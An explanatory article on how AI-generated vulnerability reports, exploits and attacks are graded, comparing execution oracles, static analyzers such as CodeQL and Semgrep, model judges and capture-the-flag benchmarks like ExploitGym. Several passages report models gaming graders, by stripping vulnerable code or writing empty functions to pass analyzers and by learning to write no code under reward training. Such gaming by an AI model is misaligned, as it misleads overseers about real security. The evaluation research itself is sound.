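# Running the attack or reading the code: how AI-generated cyberattacks are graded

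## What is being graded when an AI model produces an attack?

Large language models can find security flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. AI companies measure this ability, research groups publish benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) that rank models by it, and software maintainers receive the reports that the models write. All of them need a grader, a person or procedure that decides whether a model has found or attacked what it claims. Graders assess offensive output, which is anything a model produces towards an attack. There are three kinds of automatic grader. Execution-based verification runs the output against a target and observes the effect. Static analysis inspects code for weaknesses without running it. A model judge is a second language model that gives a verdict.

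*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic had the company's model Mythos Preview look for vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker do something the system should forbid. After several hours, the model reported a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD's file server, the program that shares a machine's files over a network. It also supplied an exploit, an attack that turns a vulnerability into a concrete gain. The exploit worked, and it could give anyone on the internet complete control of the server. The researchers admit that from the source code alone they might have thought the flaw unexploitable, because a standard protection normally stops attacks of this type, but that protection was missing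 at this one place in the code.

### The ladder of claims

A flaw report with an exploit attached contains several claims, and a grader may find the earlier ones true and the later ones false.

1. The flaw exists: the code contains the mistake that the model describes.
2. Input can reach it: the server executes the faulty code in response to something an outsider sends.
3. It can be triggered: some input makes the mistake take effect, for instance by crashing the server.
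4. It yields control: the attacker can steer the effect towards reading protected data or running code.
5. The attack works on a defended target, where mitigations such as randomised memory addresses are switched on.
6. It is worth something to an attacker, given its reliability, stealth, cost and reach. This is its operational value.

Software suppliers use much the same distinctions when they declare that a flaw does not affect their product. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists five reasons for declaring a product unaffected by a known vulnerability: the product lacks the component, the component lacks the faulty code, the program never executes that code, an attacker cannot control it, or a built-in protection blocks the attack. In two of the examples, the product contains EternalBlue,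 a famous file-sharing flaw. One product has its file-sharing ports disabled, and the user cannot enable them. The other leaves the port open behind a firewall that the user cannot change. Neither owner needs to act, though a grader who only read the file-sharing code would call both products vulnerable. The guidance does not cover chained attacks, in which one flaw opens the way to another, so a declaration that is correct for a single flaw may be wrong when an attacker combines two.

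A model's result can change a great deal depending on how many stages of an attack the grader checks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It gave each model the official repair, so the existence of the flaw was never in doubt, and checked 16 steps between executing the faulty code and running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both reached the faulty code in all 41 cases. Mythos Preview triggered the flaw in 37 cases and GPT-5.5 in 27, so the two would have looked fairly similar if the benchmark had stopped there. Under the same conditions, Mythos Preview ran its own code in 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in none.

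Lee and Brumley kept V8's normal protections on, so their top step tests gaining control and overcoming those protections together. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests them separately. With protections off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of 898 vulnerabilities. When the researchers repeated those 157 with standard protections on, 45 still succeeded.

Operational value is harder to measure. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes reliability critical for exploits that people buy and sell. They do measure value in dollars for one kind of target, smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In a simulation with 12 contracts, Mythos Preview took about $35 million. That figure measures what the contracts held and doesn't account for whether a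 thief could have kept the money.

### What each kind of output claims

A model can stop at any point on the way to an attack, and what it hands over determines which claims need testing.

| Offensive output | What the model claims | What stays open even if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Reported vulnerability | The flaw exists and, usually, input can reach it | Whether anyone can trigger it or gain control |
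| Crashing input | Input reaches the flaw and triggers it | Control, defended targets, operational value |
| Exploit | The flaw yields control on a stated target | Other configurations, operational value |
| Malicious program | The program does its harmful work once it runs | How it would get onto a machine, and whether defenders would notice it |
| Attack plan | A series of steps would succeed against a described target | Every step, until somebody carries it out |
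| Whole intrusion | A chain of steps led from outside a network to a goal within it | Whether it would work on another network, or one with better monitoring |

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or program meant to show that a vulnerability can be triggered, and the most common kind is an input that causes a crash. Cheng and colleagues stress that a PoC shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it. Malicious programs don't fit the ladder well, because a program that encrypts a victim's files needs no flaw once someone has started it. The grader then has to test the program's behaviour and can skip the questions about the target's code.

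Written reports often claim more than they support. In May 2025 the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's model o3 the source code of ksmbd, the file server inside the Linux kernel. Heelan recounts in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that o3 had no tools and ran nothing. It found a real and previously unknown flaw, in which one part of the server keeps using memory that another part has already released. Its report also claimed that the flaw leads to running code inside the kernel. The maintainers' fix supports the claim that the flaw exists, but the claim about running code needs separate evidence. A grader who marks the whole report "correct" has accepted that second claim without checking it.

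Much of the published research concerns the lower claims. Wang and colleagues compare eleven earlier security benchmarks and find that only four include exploitation tasks, and none of those four has more than 200 tasks. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, in which the model must produce an input that reproduces a known flaw.

### The three graders

In execution-based verification, the grader starts the target in an isolated environment, delivers the model's output and looks for an effect. A rule called the oracle determines from that effect whether the attempt succeeded. Wang and colleagues place a freshly generated secret, called a flag, where only an attacker with unauthorised privileges could read it, and the model has to submit it. Lee and Brumley use a patched-version check, which runs the same input on the flawed and repaired programs and compares the results. Graders can also detect memory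 errors with sanitizers, which are instrumentation compiled into a program to report such errors as they occur. Oracles of this kind need a visible event. Carlini and colleagues could confirm memory errors almost perfectly, but they could not confirm logic flaws, such as a login routine that lets the wrong person in, with the same certainty, because the program never does anything that a tool would recognise as forbidden.

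Static analysis examines the text of a program. Tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep apply rules to that text, such as one that finds paths from network input to a dangerous operation. In the file-server case, an analyst would naturally apply these tools to the server. The result helps show whether the flaw exists and whether input can reach it, but reveals little about whether the accompanying exploit works. When the model's output is a malicious program, the analyst can inspect that program directly.

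A model judge reads the material the grader gives it, such as a report, source code, or the record of everything the attacking model did. Some judges can also run tools. Judges can be used for questions for which nobody has written an oracle. For example, Carlini and colleagues have a final copy of the model check whether each reported flaw is "real and interesting", and Wang and colleagues use judges to decide whether a successful attack used the assigned vulnerability or a different one. A judge's verdict is an interpretation of the evidence, so its reliability has to be measured separately.

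### What success, failure and silence are worth

A successful run shows that an effect is possible in the environment where it happened, but a failed run shows far less. Wang and colleagues list causes of failure unrelated to the target. The model may refuse on safety grounds, as GPT-5.4 did 36 times, misuse its tools, or run out of time. Sometimes a run fails because no exploit exists, but from outside that looks the same as the other failures. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times within a two-hour limit. When the researchers pooled all models and added longer runs, the total rose to 239, so at least 82 of Mythos Preview's failures involved vulnerabilities that another model or a longer attempt could exploit.

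A flaw may be exploitable even if its proof of concept (PoC) does no visible harm. In one case, the supplied input caused only a harmless error message on the ordinary build of V8. GPT-5.4 worked out why, wrote a different input for the same flaw and ended up running code, with several protections switched off.

When static analysis raises an alarm, a dangerous path may exist, but someone still has to find out whether real input can follow it. A file that raises no alarm matched none of the applied rules, and it may still be vulnerable. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Semgrep and the Python analyzer Bandit over 1,355 Python files, and 654 produced no alarm. A language model then proposed weaknesses in those 654 files and wrote attacks to test them. It confirmed at least one weakness in 83 of these files, about one in eight. The confirmed weaknesses included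 weak random-number generators, a category that neither tool had flagged anywhere in the collection.

That rate should not be applied to ordinary software, because most of the confirmed cases came from a single collection of adversarial test programs. The same model also proposed and tested the weaknesses, so it may have confirmed its own mistakes. The finding about silence holds even if only some of the 83 are real.

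### Why no analyzer can be right about every program

Better rules would close some of these gaps, but closing all of them is mathematically impossible. Suppose an analyzer always finishes and correctly determines whether any given program can ever overwrite memory it should leave alone. To find out whether an arbitrary program P finishes, someone could write a second program that runs P inside an interpreter that keeps it away from that memory, then overwrites the memory if P finishes. The second program misbehaves exactly when P finishes, so analyzing it would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

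In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. This result is known as Rice's theorem. An analyzer that always answers yes or no must therefore miss some dangerous programs or raise alarms on some safe ones. Its designers can choose which error to prefer, or let it answer "don't know". They can also get perfect answers for restricted classes of programs. Because real computers have finite memory, an analyzer could in principle check every possible state, but almost any useful program has too many states for this to be practical.

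The theorem also applies to a model used as a judge, because the model is itself a program. Running the code only partly avoids this limit. One run in which the overwrite happens settles the question, but no number of harmless runs can, because the next input might cause the overwrite.

### Counting the errors

Every grader makes mistakes, and its users need to know how many and of which kind. A positive is a claim that the grader accepts, which an analyzer does by raising an alarm. A true positive is an accepted claim that is true, and a false positive is an accepted claim that is false. A false negative is a true claim that the grader rejected or missed, and a true negative is a false claim that it rejected. The invented counts below are for a grader that examined 1,000 reported vulnerabilities.

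| | Flaw is real | Flaw is not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 80 true positives (TP) | 90 false positives (FP) | 170 |
| Grader rejects | 20 false negatives (FN) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures follow from the table:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170, or 47%. This is the share of accepted reports that are real.
- Recall, also known as sensitivity, = TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100, or 80%. This is the share of real flaws that the grader accepts.
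- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 810 / 900, or 90%. This is the share of unreal flaws that the grader rejects.

This grader correctly rejects nine out of ten unreal flaws, but more than half of the reports it accepts are still wrong because unreal flaws far outnumber real ones in the test set. If the same grader were given 500 real and 500 unreal reports, its precision would rise to 89% (400 of 450). A precision figure therefore means little without the proportion of true claims in the test set.

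Whether a grader's verdict is correct also depends on the claim being tested. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the video library FFmpeg that crashes the program but that they think would be hard to turn into a working exploit. If they are right, a grader that accepts every crash would record a true positive if the claim is that the flaw can be triggered, but a false positive if the claim is that it gives an attacker control.

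Measuring recall also requires knowing which flaws are there. Heelan could test o3 on a ksmbd flaw because he had already found it by hand. The model reported the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and reported no bug in 66. He also counts 28 false positives, but we can't calculate precision from these figures because they mix runs with reports and add up to 102. In a search for unknown flaws, nobody has the full list. A grader also can't safely count every unconfirmed report as false. Pourleyli and colleagues failed to trigger 208 of their 394 suspected weaknesses and rightly decline to call those false alarms.

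### When the model knows more than the grader

Asking an expert was long the obvious way to settle a doubtful report, but the number of reports now makes this difficult. Carlini and colleagues have thousands of suspected serious vulnerabilities waiting for disclosure, and professional reviewers had manually checked 198 reports at the time of writing. The reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of those, and the company says it may eventually have to relax human review.

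Experts may also lack the knowledge they need, and when they may be wrong, agreement with them is no longer a good test of a grader. Heelan had written a fix for the ksmbd flaw he found himself, and he realized it was insufficient only when he read o3's report on the related flaw. Carlini and colleagues, who are not kernel developers, say they are very confident that two exploits for the Linux kernel work, because running them gives full control of the machine, but are less sure of their own explanation of how they work.

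Cheng and colleagues quote Seunghyun Lee, co-author of ExploitBench, on a plan for exploiting a V8 flaw that he had once discussed with another specialist. The two dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. If Lee had graded a written version of the plan, he might well have marked it as unworkable. An oracle that checks for code execution does not rely on a judgment of whether the plan is feasible.

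## What can CodeQL and Semgrep tell a grader, and how often are they wrong?

The security rules of Semgrep and CodeQL usually refer to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue in which the US non-profit MITRE numbers each type of software weakness. Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, count 943 entries in the catalogue and note that analyzers have rules for only some of them. The rule set a grader chooses therefore affects the verdict.

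### How Semgrep matches code

Semgrep parses source code into a syntax tree, which records how a program's expressions and statements fit together. A rule is a short piece of code with gaps in it, and it can list exceptions. For example, the pattern `db.execute("..." + $X)` matches every call to `db.execute` that joins fixed text to something else. Spacing, comments and variable names make no difference because Semgrep compares the code's structure, not its characters. For each match, Semgrep reports the file, the line and the rule's explanation.

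Pattern matching is quick, and a reviewer can check a rule by reading it. However, a pattern describes how one operation is written, and whether that operation is dangerous often depends on where its data came from. Semgrep therefore also has a mode that follows data through the code. The free edition does this mainly within a single function, while the commercial edition can follow data across functions and files.

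### How CodeQL follows data

CodeQL first converts the whole program into a database that records its functions, variables and calls, and the order in which statements can run. For compiled languages such as C++, it usually does this while the compiler builds the program, so the grader often needs source code that compiles.

An analyst then runs queries on the database. A typical security query defines sources, sinks and barriers. A source is a place where untrusted data enters, such as a field in a web request. A sink is an operation that becomes dangerous if an attacker controls its input, such as a database command. A barrier is a step that makes the data safe. CodeQL searches for a route from a source to a sink that passes no barrier, and it can follow a value through many functions and files. If it finds one, it lists every step so a reviewer can check them.

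CodeQL also needs descriptions of what library functions do with the data they receive, because its database often leaves out the library's code. If a description is missing, CodeQL may be unable to follow the data through that function, and the query then reports nothing.

### A false alarm and a miss

The following invented program manages invoices on a website. One function is safe but likely to trigger a false alarm, and another has a serious flaw that ordinary rules don't cover.

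```python
def letters_only(text):
    return "".join(c for c in text if c.isalpha())

@app.get("/invoices")
def list_invoices():
    customer = letters_only(request.args["customer"])
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + customer + "'")

@app.post("/invoices/delete")
def delete_invoice():
    db.execute("DELETE FROM invoices WHERE id = ?", [request.form["id"]])
    return "deleted"
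```

An attacker would have to insert a quotation mark to alter the database command in `list_invoices`, but `letters_only` removes every character that isn't a letter. An analyzer will still raise an alarm if its rules don't list `letters_only` as a barrier, because data from a web request ends up in the text of the command. The grader can add the filter to the rule, but someone first has to read the filter and decide that it is sound.

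The flaw is in `delete_invoice`, which never checks who is making the request, so any visitor can delete any customer's invoice. A rule for database injection finds nothing wrong there, because the program passes the invoice number separately from the command and the number cannot change what the command does. The flaw is a missing permission check, and nothing in the code indicates that the check should exist. A developer could write a rule that requires a permission check before every deletion, but would need to know which deletions should be restricted.

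### Analyzing the target and analyzing the attack

In this example, the analyzer reads the target's code and flags possible weaknesses in it. An exploit is also a program, so a grader could run Semgrep or CodeQL on it, but the alarms would then be about weaknesses in the exploit script. For instance, the script might skip a certificate check or pass unfiltered text to a command line on the attacker's own machine. Neither alarm would help the grader judge whether the script breaks into the target.

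Two versions of an exploit may differ by a single number, such as a memory address, and only one may work. No general rule can tell which, because the correct number depends on the target, which is not in the script. An analyzer that also had the target's code could still be wrong, since in the FreeBSD case even experts might have misjudged the flaw from the source code alone.

Analyzers are somewhat more useful for malicious programs. An analyst can write rules that detect code for harmful behaviour, such as encrypting every file in a folder or sending stored passwords to an outside address. An alarm then shows that the program contains such code, but the grader still has to run it to find out whether it works.

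### What an analyzer can support

A model-written vulnerability report often names a file, a line, a type of weakness and the route input takes to reach that line. A grader can turn this into a CodeQL query with the claimed entry point as the source and the claimed faulty operation as the sink. If the query finds a route, this supports the first two claims on the ladder, provided that real input can satisfy all the conditions along it. If the query finds no route, the report may be wrong, or the query may lack a description of a library that the input passes through. Some flaws can't be checked by searching for data routes alone. For the ksmbd flaw that o3 reported, a query would have to represent when the server releases memory and which other parts of the server may still be using it.

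Researchers most often use analyzers to check whether ordinary code written by a model is vulnerable. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) reviewed nine studies of secure code generation published in leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used static analyzers to evaluate the code, and four of those eight included no manual inspection. Most of the evidence on the analyzers' errors comes from these studies, although the code they evaluate is not an attack.

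Analyzers can also screen many files or reports so that more expensive graders examine only some of them. Some systems use the routes CodeQL finds to help a model write a PoC.

### Error rates against human labels

Measuring how often an analyzer misses vulnerabilities requires ground truth, meaning labels that the researchers treat as correct. Firouzi and Ghafari labelled 1,080 Python samples by hand. GPT-4o had written the samples by answering 108 tasks ten times each, then criticising and revising its answers. Each task invites one particular weakness, and one reviewer checked every sample for only that weakness. A second reviewer independently labelled 108 of the samples. The two reviewers' agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By these labels, 39% of the samples were vulnerable.

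Semgrep passed 60% of the samples as secure, close to the human result of 61%, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The published recall and precision imply that, for every 100 samples, Semgrep correctly flagged 21 of the 39 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged about 19 of the 61 secure ones. CodeQL passed 80% as secure, correctly flagging about 13 of the 39 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagging about 7 of the 61 secure ones.

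The paper reports that Semgrep agreed with the human labels 65% of the time and CodeQL 61%, but its recall and precision figures imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL. Both sets of figures are poor, since a grader that called every sample secure would have agreed with the human labels 61% of the time.

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, compared CodeQL and two other analyzers, Bandit and Bearer, against a manual check of a random sample of generated Python code. The text gives the sample size as 44, but the published counts for each tool add up to 42, of which 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL missed 19 of the 21, Bandit missed 18 and Bearer missed 12. The sample is small and comes from a single model that other researchers had retrained to write safer code, so these exact miss rates may not hold for other generated code.

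*RealVuln*, a benchmark by Pellew and Raza (2026), uses 26 complete web applications that their developers made vulnerable on purpose, mostly for teaching. Together they contain about 20,000 lines of Python. Pellew and Raza labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, as well as 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. An alarm counts as correct only if it gives the right file, an acceptable type of weakness and a line within ten lines of the labelled code. The benchmark includes the analyzers Semgrep, Snyk and SonarQube, but not CodeQL.

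| Study | Analyzer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firouzi and Ghafari | CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| | Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Dai and colleagues | CodeQL | 10% (2 of 21) | 100% (2 of 2) |
| | Bandit | 14% (3 of 21) | 60% (3 of 5) |
| | Bearer | 43% (9 of 21) | 60% (9 of 15) |
| Pellew and Raza | Semgrep | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| | Snyk | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| | SonarQube | 6.5% | 61.1% |

Semgrep's recall is three times as high in one study as in another, for several possible reasons. Firouzi and Ghafari used short samples and asked about one weakness in each, whereas RealVuln required an analyzer to find every labelled flaw in an application and locate it correctly. RealVuln's labels also include interfaces that lack a login by design, and an analyzer would struggle to recognize these as flaws. Pellew and Raza ran every tool with its default settings and acknowledge that tuning could change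 the results.

The precision figures may be too low. RealVuln counts any alarm that matches no label as false, even if it describes a real flaw that the labellers overlooked. The tools in Firouzi and Ghafari's study often reported a different weakness from the one a task was meant to test, and nobody checked whether those reports were right. If the comparison counted them as alarms, some of its false positives may be real flaws.

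Pellew and Raza also sell a scanner. It ranks first in their benchmark by their preferred measure, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision, but the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first when the two have equal weight. Their product's ranking therefore deserves caution. Semgrep's low score is easier to check because they have published the labels, raw results and scoring code.

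These figures are only indirect evidence for a grader of offensive output, because none of the studies tested whether an analyzer can tell a correct vulnerability report written by a model from an incorrect one. That task may be easier, because the report already states where to look, or harder, because models now report flaws in large, heavily reviewed programs, where flaws with simple patterns are less likely to have survived.

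### Combining analyzers

Firouzi and Ghafari also found that requiring an alarm from both CodeQL and Semgrep raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%. A grader could instead accept an alarm from either tool. The published figures imply that this would find about 58% of the vulnerable samples, only slightly more than Semgrep finds alone, and that about half of the alarms would be false.

Different analyzers can also give very different scores to the same code. Dai and colleagues used three of them to score code that a retrained version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for 1,140 tasks. CodeQL passed 99% of the code as secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. One type of weakness, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm, accounted for 200 of Bearer's findings.

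### Error rates against attacks that ran

Human reviewers can overlook flaws or disagree about what counts as one, so Pourleyli and colleagues used attacks as ground truth. A language model tried to attack Python files in which neither Semgrep nor Bandit had found anything, and it confirmed weaknesses in about one in eight. The study measured only weaknesses the tools missed, because nobody tested whether their alarms on the other 701 files were correct. The attacks also covered only weaknesses that the language model had suspected.

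The confirmation rate also varied greatly depending on where the code came from. In RedCode, a collection of adversarial test programs, the model confirmed 106 of 315 suspected weaknesses. In SecurityEval, a set of hand-selected programming tasks, it confirmed 2 of 37.

"Confirmed" sometimes means less than a successful attack. The model confirmed all 29 cases of weak random numbers that it had suspected, but the researchers explain that this often required showing only that the program used a generator unsuitable for cryptography. That shows a property of the code, but claiming an attack would also require showing that an attacker gains something by predicting the numbers.

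### Which weaknesses cause the errors

Missing checks are the flaws these tools most clearly overlook. Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed six cases of missing authorization, the same kind of flaw as in `delete_invoice`, but neither Semgrep nor Bandit had reported that type anywhere in the 1,355 files. Neither tool reported any password hashes that take too little computation to guess (nine confirmed cases), programs that set no limit on the resources they allocate (six) or outside control of file names (six).

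An analyzer can have a rule for a type of weakness and still miss examples of it. Uncontrolled use of memory or computing time was the most frequently confirmed weakness, with 27 cases in files that had produced no alarm, even though Bandit had reported this type in other files. Pourleyli and colleagues explain that such problems often show up only when the program runs.

Data-flow analysis is designed to find problems like injection flaws, yet analyzers miss many of them too. In Pellew and Raza's benchmark, the rule-based tools found 32% of database injection flaws and 24% of command injection flaws, while the best language models found 95% and 83%. But the benchmark's applications are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

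CodeQL misses some flaws because the code sample is too short to show where untrusted input enters. Dai and colleagues describe a function that runs whatever shell script its caller names. They count it as command injection, but CodeQL reported nothing, even with an extended set of rules for that weakness. The task had asked for a function that runs a supplied script, so whether the result is dangerous depends on who supplies the script, which a single function doesn't show. Many of CodeQL's standard queries treat a web request as untrusted but not an ordinary function argument. CodeQL may therefore do better on complete applications than its result in this study suggests.

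Home-made filters can cause CodeQL and Semgrep to miss flaws as well as raise false alarms. In an example from Firouzi and Ghafari, GPT-4o wrote a function that redirects visitors to another web address. The function checks the address against a text pattern meant to allow only one domain, but some specially written addresses can pass the check and lead elsewhere. Neither tool flagged it. GPT-4o had often presented this code as secure, and it found the remaining problems only after the researchers hinted at the kind of weakness to look for.

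False alarms often come from safe operations that resemble dangerous ones. One of RealVuln's traps is a login function that passes the visitor's input to a database library. It looks like an injection flaw, but the library automatically keeps the input separate from the command. False alarms are also common in practice. Pellew and Raza cite a report in which the company Ghost Security classified 91% of 2,166 findings as noise. They also cite evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which 8% to 30% of warnings were relevant to security, depending on the tool and the programming language.

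### From CyberSecEval to tests that run

In 2023, Meta released CyberSecEval, a collection of security tests for language models. Part of it measured how often models write insecure code. A detector searched each answer for patterns associated with known weaknesses, and a model's score was the share of its answers that the detector did not flag. This let Meta grade thousands of answers in several programming languages without running any of them.

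Liu and colleagues later kept the tasks but replaced the detector with CodeGuru, an analyzer from Amazon, because they considered the detector's pattern matching too inaccurate. In an appendix, they compare CodeGuru with CodeQL on code from four models. CodeQL flagged between 0.7% and 6.1% of each model's answers, and CodeGuru between 0.6% and 5.9%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where CodeGuru flagged about a third of the answers from one of those models, o4-mini, as insecure.

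Liu and colleagues conclude that CodeGuru matches or exceeds CodeQL at detecting vulnerabilities, but their comparison has no ground truth, so a tool that flags more code may be finding more flaws or raising more false alarms. The individual examples they give as support are open to dispute. In one, o4-mini wrote a program that opens and locks a file so that only one copy of the program can run at a time. CodeQL flagged an unused variable, which the researchers call a false positive. CodeGuru flagged the program for never closing the file, which they call correct. But a program that gets the lock has to keep the file open, because closing it would release the lock. The warning is reasonable only for the branch in which another copy already holds the lock.

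In another example, CodeGuru flagged the use of SHA-1, an outdated method for computing a short fingerprint of data, and CodeQL did not. The task had explicitly asked for SHA-1, which is dangerous only when security depends on the fingerprint. Amazon also supported the research through a competition that the team entered, although Liu and colleagues say they worked independently.

A model can also raise its analyzer score without writing better code. Dai and colleagues examined 63 cases in which PromSec, a method that repeatedly revises the request given to a model, had turned working but insecure code into supposedly secure code that no longer worked. In 92% of them, the vulnerable part was simply missing from the revised code. A different method reduced one answer to its import lines and the name of an empty function, which passes every analyzer because it contains no weakness.

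Liu and colleagues met the same problem when they used CodeGuru's verdicts as a training signal. Their model could learn to pass as secure by writing no code, so they gave full reward only to answers that contained code. Training raised their 32-billion-parameter model's share of secure answers on CodeLMSec, a benchmark scored by CodeQL, from 29.2% to 94.8%. Its score on the Python part of CWEval, which runs tests and requires code to be both secure and functional, rose from 40% to 48%. The benchmarks also have different tasks, so the scoring method may not be the only reason the gains differ. When they applied SafeCoder, an earlier training method, to a smaller model, its CodeLMSec score rose from 39.6% to 97.9% while its CWEval score fell from 48% to 20%.

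### The case for analyzers

Despite these errors, analyzers have the practical advantage of not needing a running target. To run an attack on a file server, a grader has to install the right version, configure it and connect it to a network, and some targets depend on hardware or outside services that the grader doesn't have. In Pourleyli and colleagues' experiment, the model could not reliably test 46 of the 394 suspected weaknesses in an isolated environment, so those results remained inconclusive. An analyzer can examine such code as long as its source is available.

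Analyzers are also fast. In the same experiment, Semgrep and Bandit scanned all 1,355 files in 77 seconds. The language model then took 28.7 hours to look for weaknesses in the remaining 654 files and attack the ones it suspected. Liu and colleagues could check thousands of code samples with CodeGuru in less than a minute by submitting them in batches, which is fast enough to grade a model's answers throughout its training.

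The same version of an analyzer with the same rules will normally produce the same alarms for the same code, and a reviewer can read the rule behind each one. Pourleyli and colleagues had to run their language model five times on each suspected weakness and take a majority vote, because its verdict could change between runs. Language models that scan whole applications can also be unreliable. In Pellew and Raza's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 returned usable results for only 19 of the 26 applications, while Semgrep completed 25 and SonarQube completed all 26. Opus 4.6 still found 46% of the vulnerabilities overall, far more than either analyzer, so the analyzers' reliability is not decisive for a grader who cares mainly about missed vulnerabilities.

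Finally, an analyzer can examine code that no test reaches. A test covers only the path its input takes through the program, and programs often contain branches for rare errors that nobody thinks to trigger. In o4-mini's file-locking program, one branch leaves the file open, and a test reaches it only by starting a second copy of the program while the first is still running. CodeGuru flagged the problem without running the program.

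## What does a captured flag or a changed system state prove?

An analyzer can't show that an attack succeeded, so graders borrow a method from capture-the-flag hacking competitions. The organisers hide secret text inside a system, and a contestant who submits it has presumably broken in. When an attack wouldn't reveal a secret, graders look for a change in the target instead, such as an altered database record or missing money.

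### From hidden secret to verdict

The grader stores the flag where the target's access rules should keep outsiders from reaching it. The model works from a separate environment and can send the target whatever an outsider could send. If it obtains the flag, it submits the text, and a program compares it with the original. Nobody has to understand the attack, and the model's own assessment of it doesn't affect the grade.

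A correct flag shows that the model broke in only if it had no other way to get the text. A flag of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 16³² possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so even billions of guesses would almost certainly fail. But if the flag never changes, the model may have learned it in training, because contestants often publish their solutions, flag included, after a competition. The grader can prevent this by generating a new flag for each run, which also makes flags leaked from earlier runs useless. The remaining risk is a mistake in the setup that lets the model read the flag without attacking anything.

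### From competition puzzles to real software

Early benchmarks took their tasks from competitions. NYU CTF has 200 challenges from the CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023, which *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as university-level. Cybench has 40 challenges. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) classifies its grading as answer matching, which means comparing the submitted answer with a stored one. Such challenges use fairly small programs with artificial flaws. The challenge's author has normally planted one flaw and knows that it can be exploited, so a correct flag usually means that the contestant solved the intended puzzle.

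ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, tests models on 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL, 185 from the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 from the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a description of one vulnerability and an input that triggers it. It must use these to write an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges.

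The flag's location depends on the target. When the target is an ordinary program, it runs under an account with very few rights, and only a small helper program can read the flag. The model can start the helper only by making the target run code. The V8 tasks work the same way, but the researchers first removed built-in functions that would have let any script run commands or read files. In the kernel tasks, the model's program starts inside a restricted area of a virtual machine. The flag is on a separate virtual disk, which the program cannot open even if it gains administrator rights within that area. The model has to escape the area by gaining privileges in the kernel itself.

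Wang and colleagues also blocked some ways of getting the flag without an exploit. They left out programs designed to run scripts with access to files or commands, because an ordinary script could have fetched the flag. The models could download software packages and build tools, but a filter blocked the rest of the internet so they could not search for solutions.

If this setup is sound, a correct flag shows that the model ran code it should not have been able to run. A model may also gain partial control without capturing the flag, but ExploitGym gives no credit for this. For example, a model that can read any part of the target's memory but can't run code scores the same as one that achieved nothing. The 16 steps of ExploitBench would distinguish the two.

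### The right flag by another route

Wang and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if the attacking model submits the correct flag and a model judge finds that the attack used the assigned vulnerability. The judge reads the full record of the run and the files the attacking model produced. It rejects attacks that used an easier flaw elsewhere in the program or copied a known public exploit.

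| Attacking model | Flags captured | Successes with the assigned vulnerability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The counts are safer to use than the paper's percentages. The paper gives GPT-5.5's share of successes as 56.7%, but 120 out of 210 is 57.1%. Across the seven models, 206 of 575 flags, more than a third, did not count as successes.

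The researchers read some of these runs. Most often, the model had noticed a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, it concluded that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and searched for a new one by reading the source code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see what breaks.

The flag in these runs shows that the model could break into the system, but not that the assigned flaw is exploitable. An attack through a different flaw gives a maintainer good reason to repair that flaw, but no information about how urgently to repair the assigned one. Someone assessing how dangerous the model is may care more about the total number of flags, since a model that finds its own way in has done something harder than the task required. Wang and colleagues also regard the extra flags as a sign of capability, but they use the stricter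 count as their main result because it compares all models on the same flaws and covers what the maintainer wants to know.

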